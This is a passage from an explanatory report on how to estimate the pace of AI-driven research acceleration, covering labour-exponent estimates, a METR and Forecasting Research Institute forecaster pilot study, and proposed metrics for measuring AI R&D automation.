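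- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

The ideal experiment for estimating the labour exponent would randomly give some teams more people and others more compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that doubling the researchers would raise progress by 20%, the labour exponent would be about 0.26. Budgets offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. By the budget argument, this implies an exponent of about one third, near the top of METR's range.

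### Asking forecasters to make the conversion

Another approach is to describe what AI can do and ask people how fast they think progress would be. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study published in August 2025. They surveyed eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting site.

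The study's main question was about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

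The condition about month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' median forecast but barely affected the experts' forecasts. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on the day-long problems in RE-Bench, since many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

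The conversion formula would give an enormous uplift if AI could do nearly all research tasks, yet both groups put the chance of a threefold acceleration after AI succeeds at month-long projects at about one in five. They may have expected chips or the remaining human tasks to limit progress. The deadline could also explain much of their caution. Under the question's terms, AI would reach this level by 2027 and the two-year period had to fall before 2029, so AI that got there late in 2027 would have had little more than a year to speed up progress.

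METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, the experts weren't representative of their field, and some participants seem to have understood the concepts differently. The question also covers acceleration from any cause, so the answers aren't estimates of a progress multiplier. The format is still useful because the two groups' answers to the same question show which test results would bring their views closer together.

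### Proposals for new measurements

Better data may not end the disagreement about takeoff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, where participants pictured automation in different ways. In one picture, AI automates a growing share of research, and progress either takes off or fizzles out, depending on how much each advance adds. In another, AI never learns some of the tasks, and these limit the pace. In a third, research keeps requiring new kinds of human work as AI takes over the old kinds.

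A rising task fraction is compatible with all of these pictures. People who expect fast progress will see it as the start of a feedback loop. Sceptics can answer that AI is taking over the tasks easiest to specify and check, so rapid gains now only mean reaching the hard tasks sooner. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting more evidence, and some of their indicators would help distinguish the pictures. For example, the third would become more likely if researchers regularly had to take on new tasks that AI couldn't do.

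*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several concern human oversight of AI research and wouldn't calibrate either input. The table shows the proposals from both reports that come closest to calibrating one.

| Measurement | Proposed by | What it would inform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time, tracked by software | Chan and colleagues | Task fraction and elasticity | Misses thinking done away from a screen |
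| Size of the tasks given to AI, and how often people step in | Toner and colleagues | Task fraction | Details may be commercially sensitive |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Chan and colleagues | Task fraction, strictly defined | Permission doesn't show use |
| Share of advances for which AI would deserve first authorship | Toner and colleagues | Task fraction, weighted by value | Credit is a matter of judgement |
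| People, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Chan and colleagues | Multiplier, through researcher uplift | Depends on the tasks and people chosen |
| Compute needed each year for the same performance | Both | Multiplier for algorithmic progress | Doesn't identify the cause of a gain |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chan and colleagues | Labour exponent | Also changes with chip prices and wages |

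Time tracking would be especially useful because it would help estimate both the elasticity and the task fraction. In Kwa's calculation, for example, knowing how much of their time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would narrow down the elasticity. A company that starts tracking now would still lack data on how its researchers divided their time before AI, and its researchers would have to accept software that monitors their screens.

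Staff numbers are a less reliable guide to the task fraction than they seem. Chan and colleagues point out that people become more valuable while they are still needed for bottleneck tasks. A company's research headcount could therefore rise until shortly before full automation, even as AI takes over more of the work. Surveys of uplift can also miss automated tasks, since researchers may stop mentioning a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

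Spending shares may be easier to obtain, because companies already have the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Those totals would be enough to estimate an average labour exponent, but modelling a single leading company would require that company's own figures.
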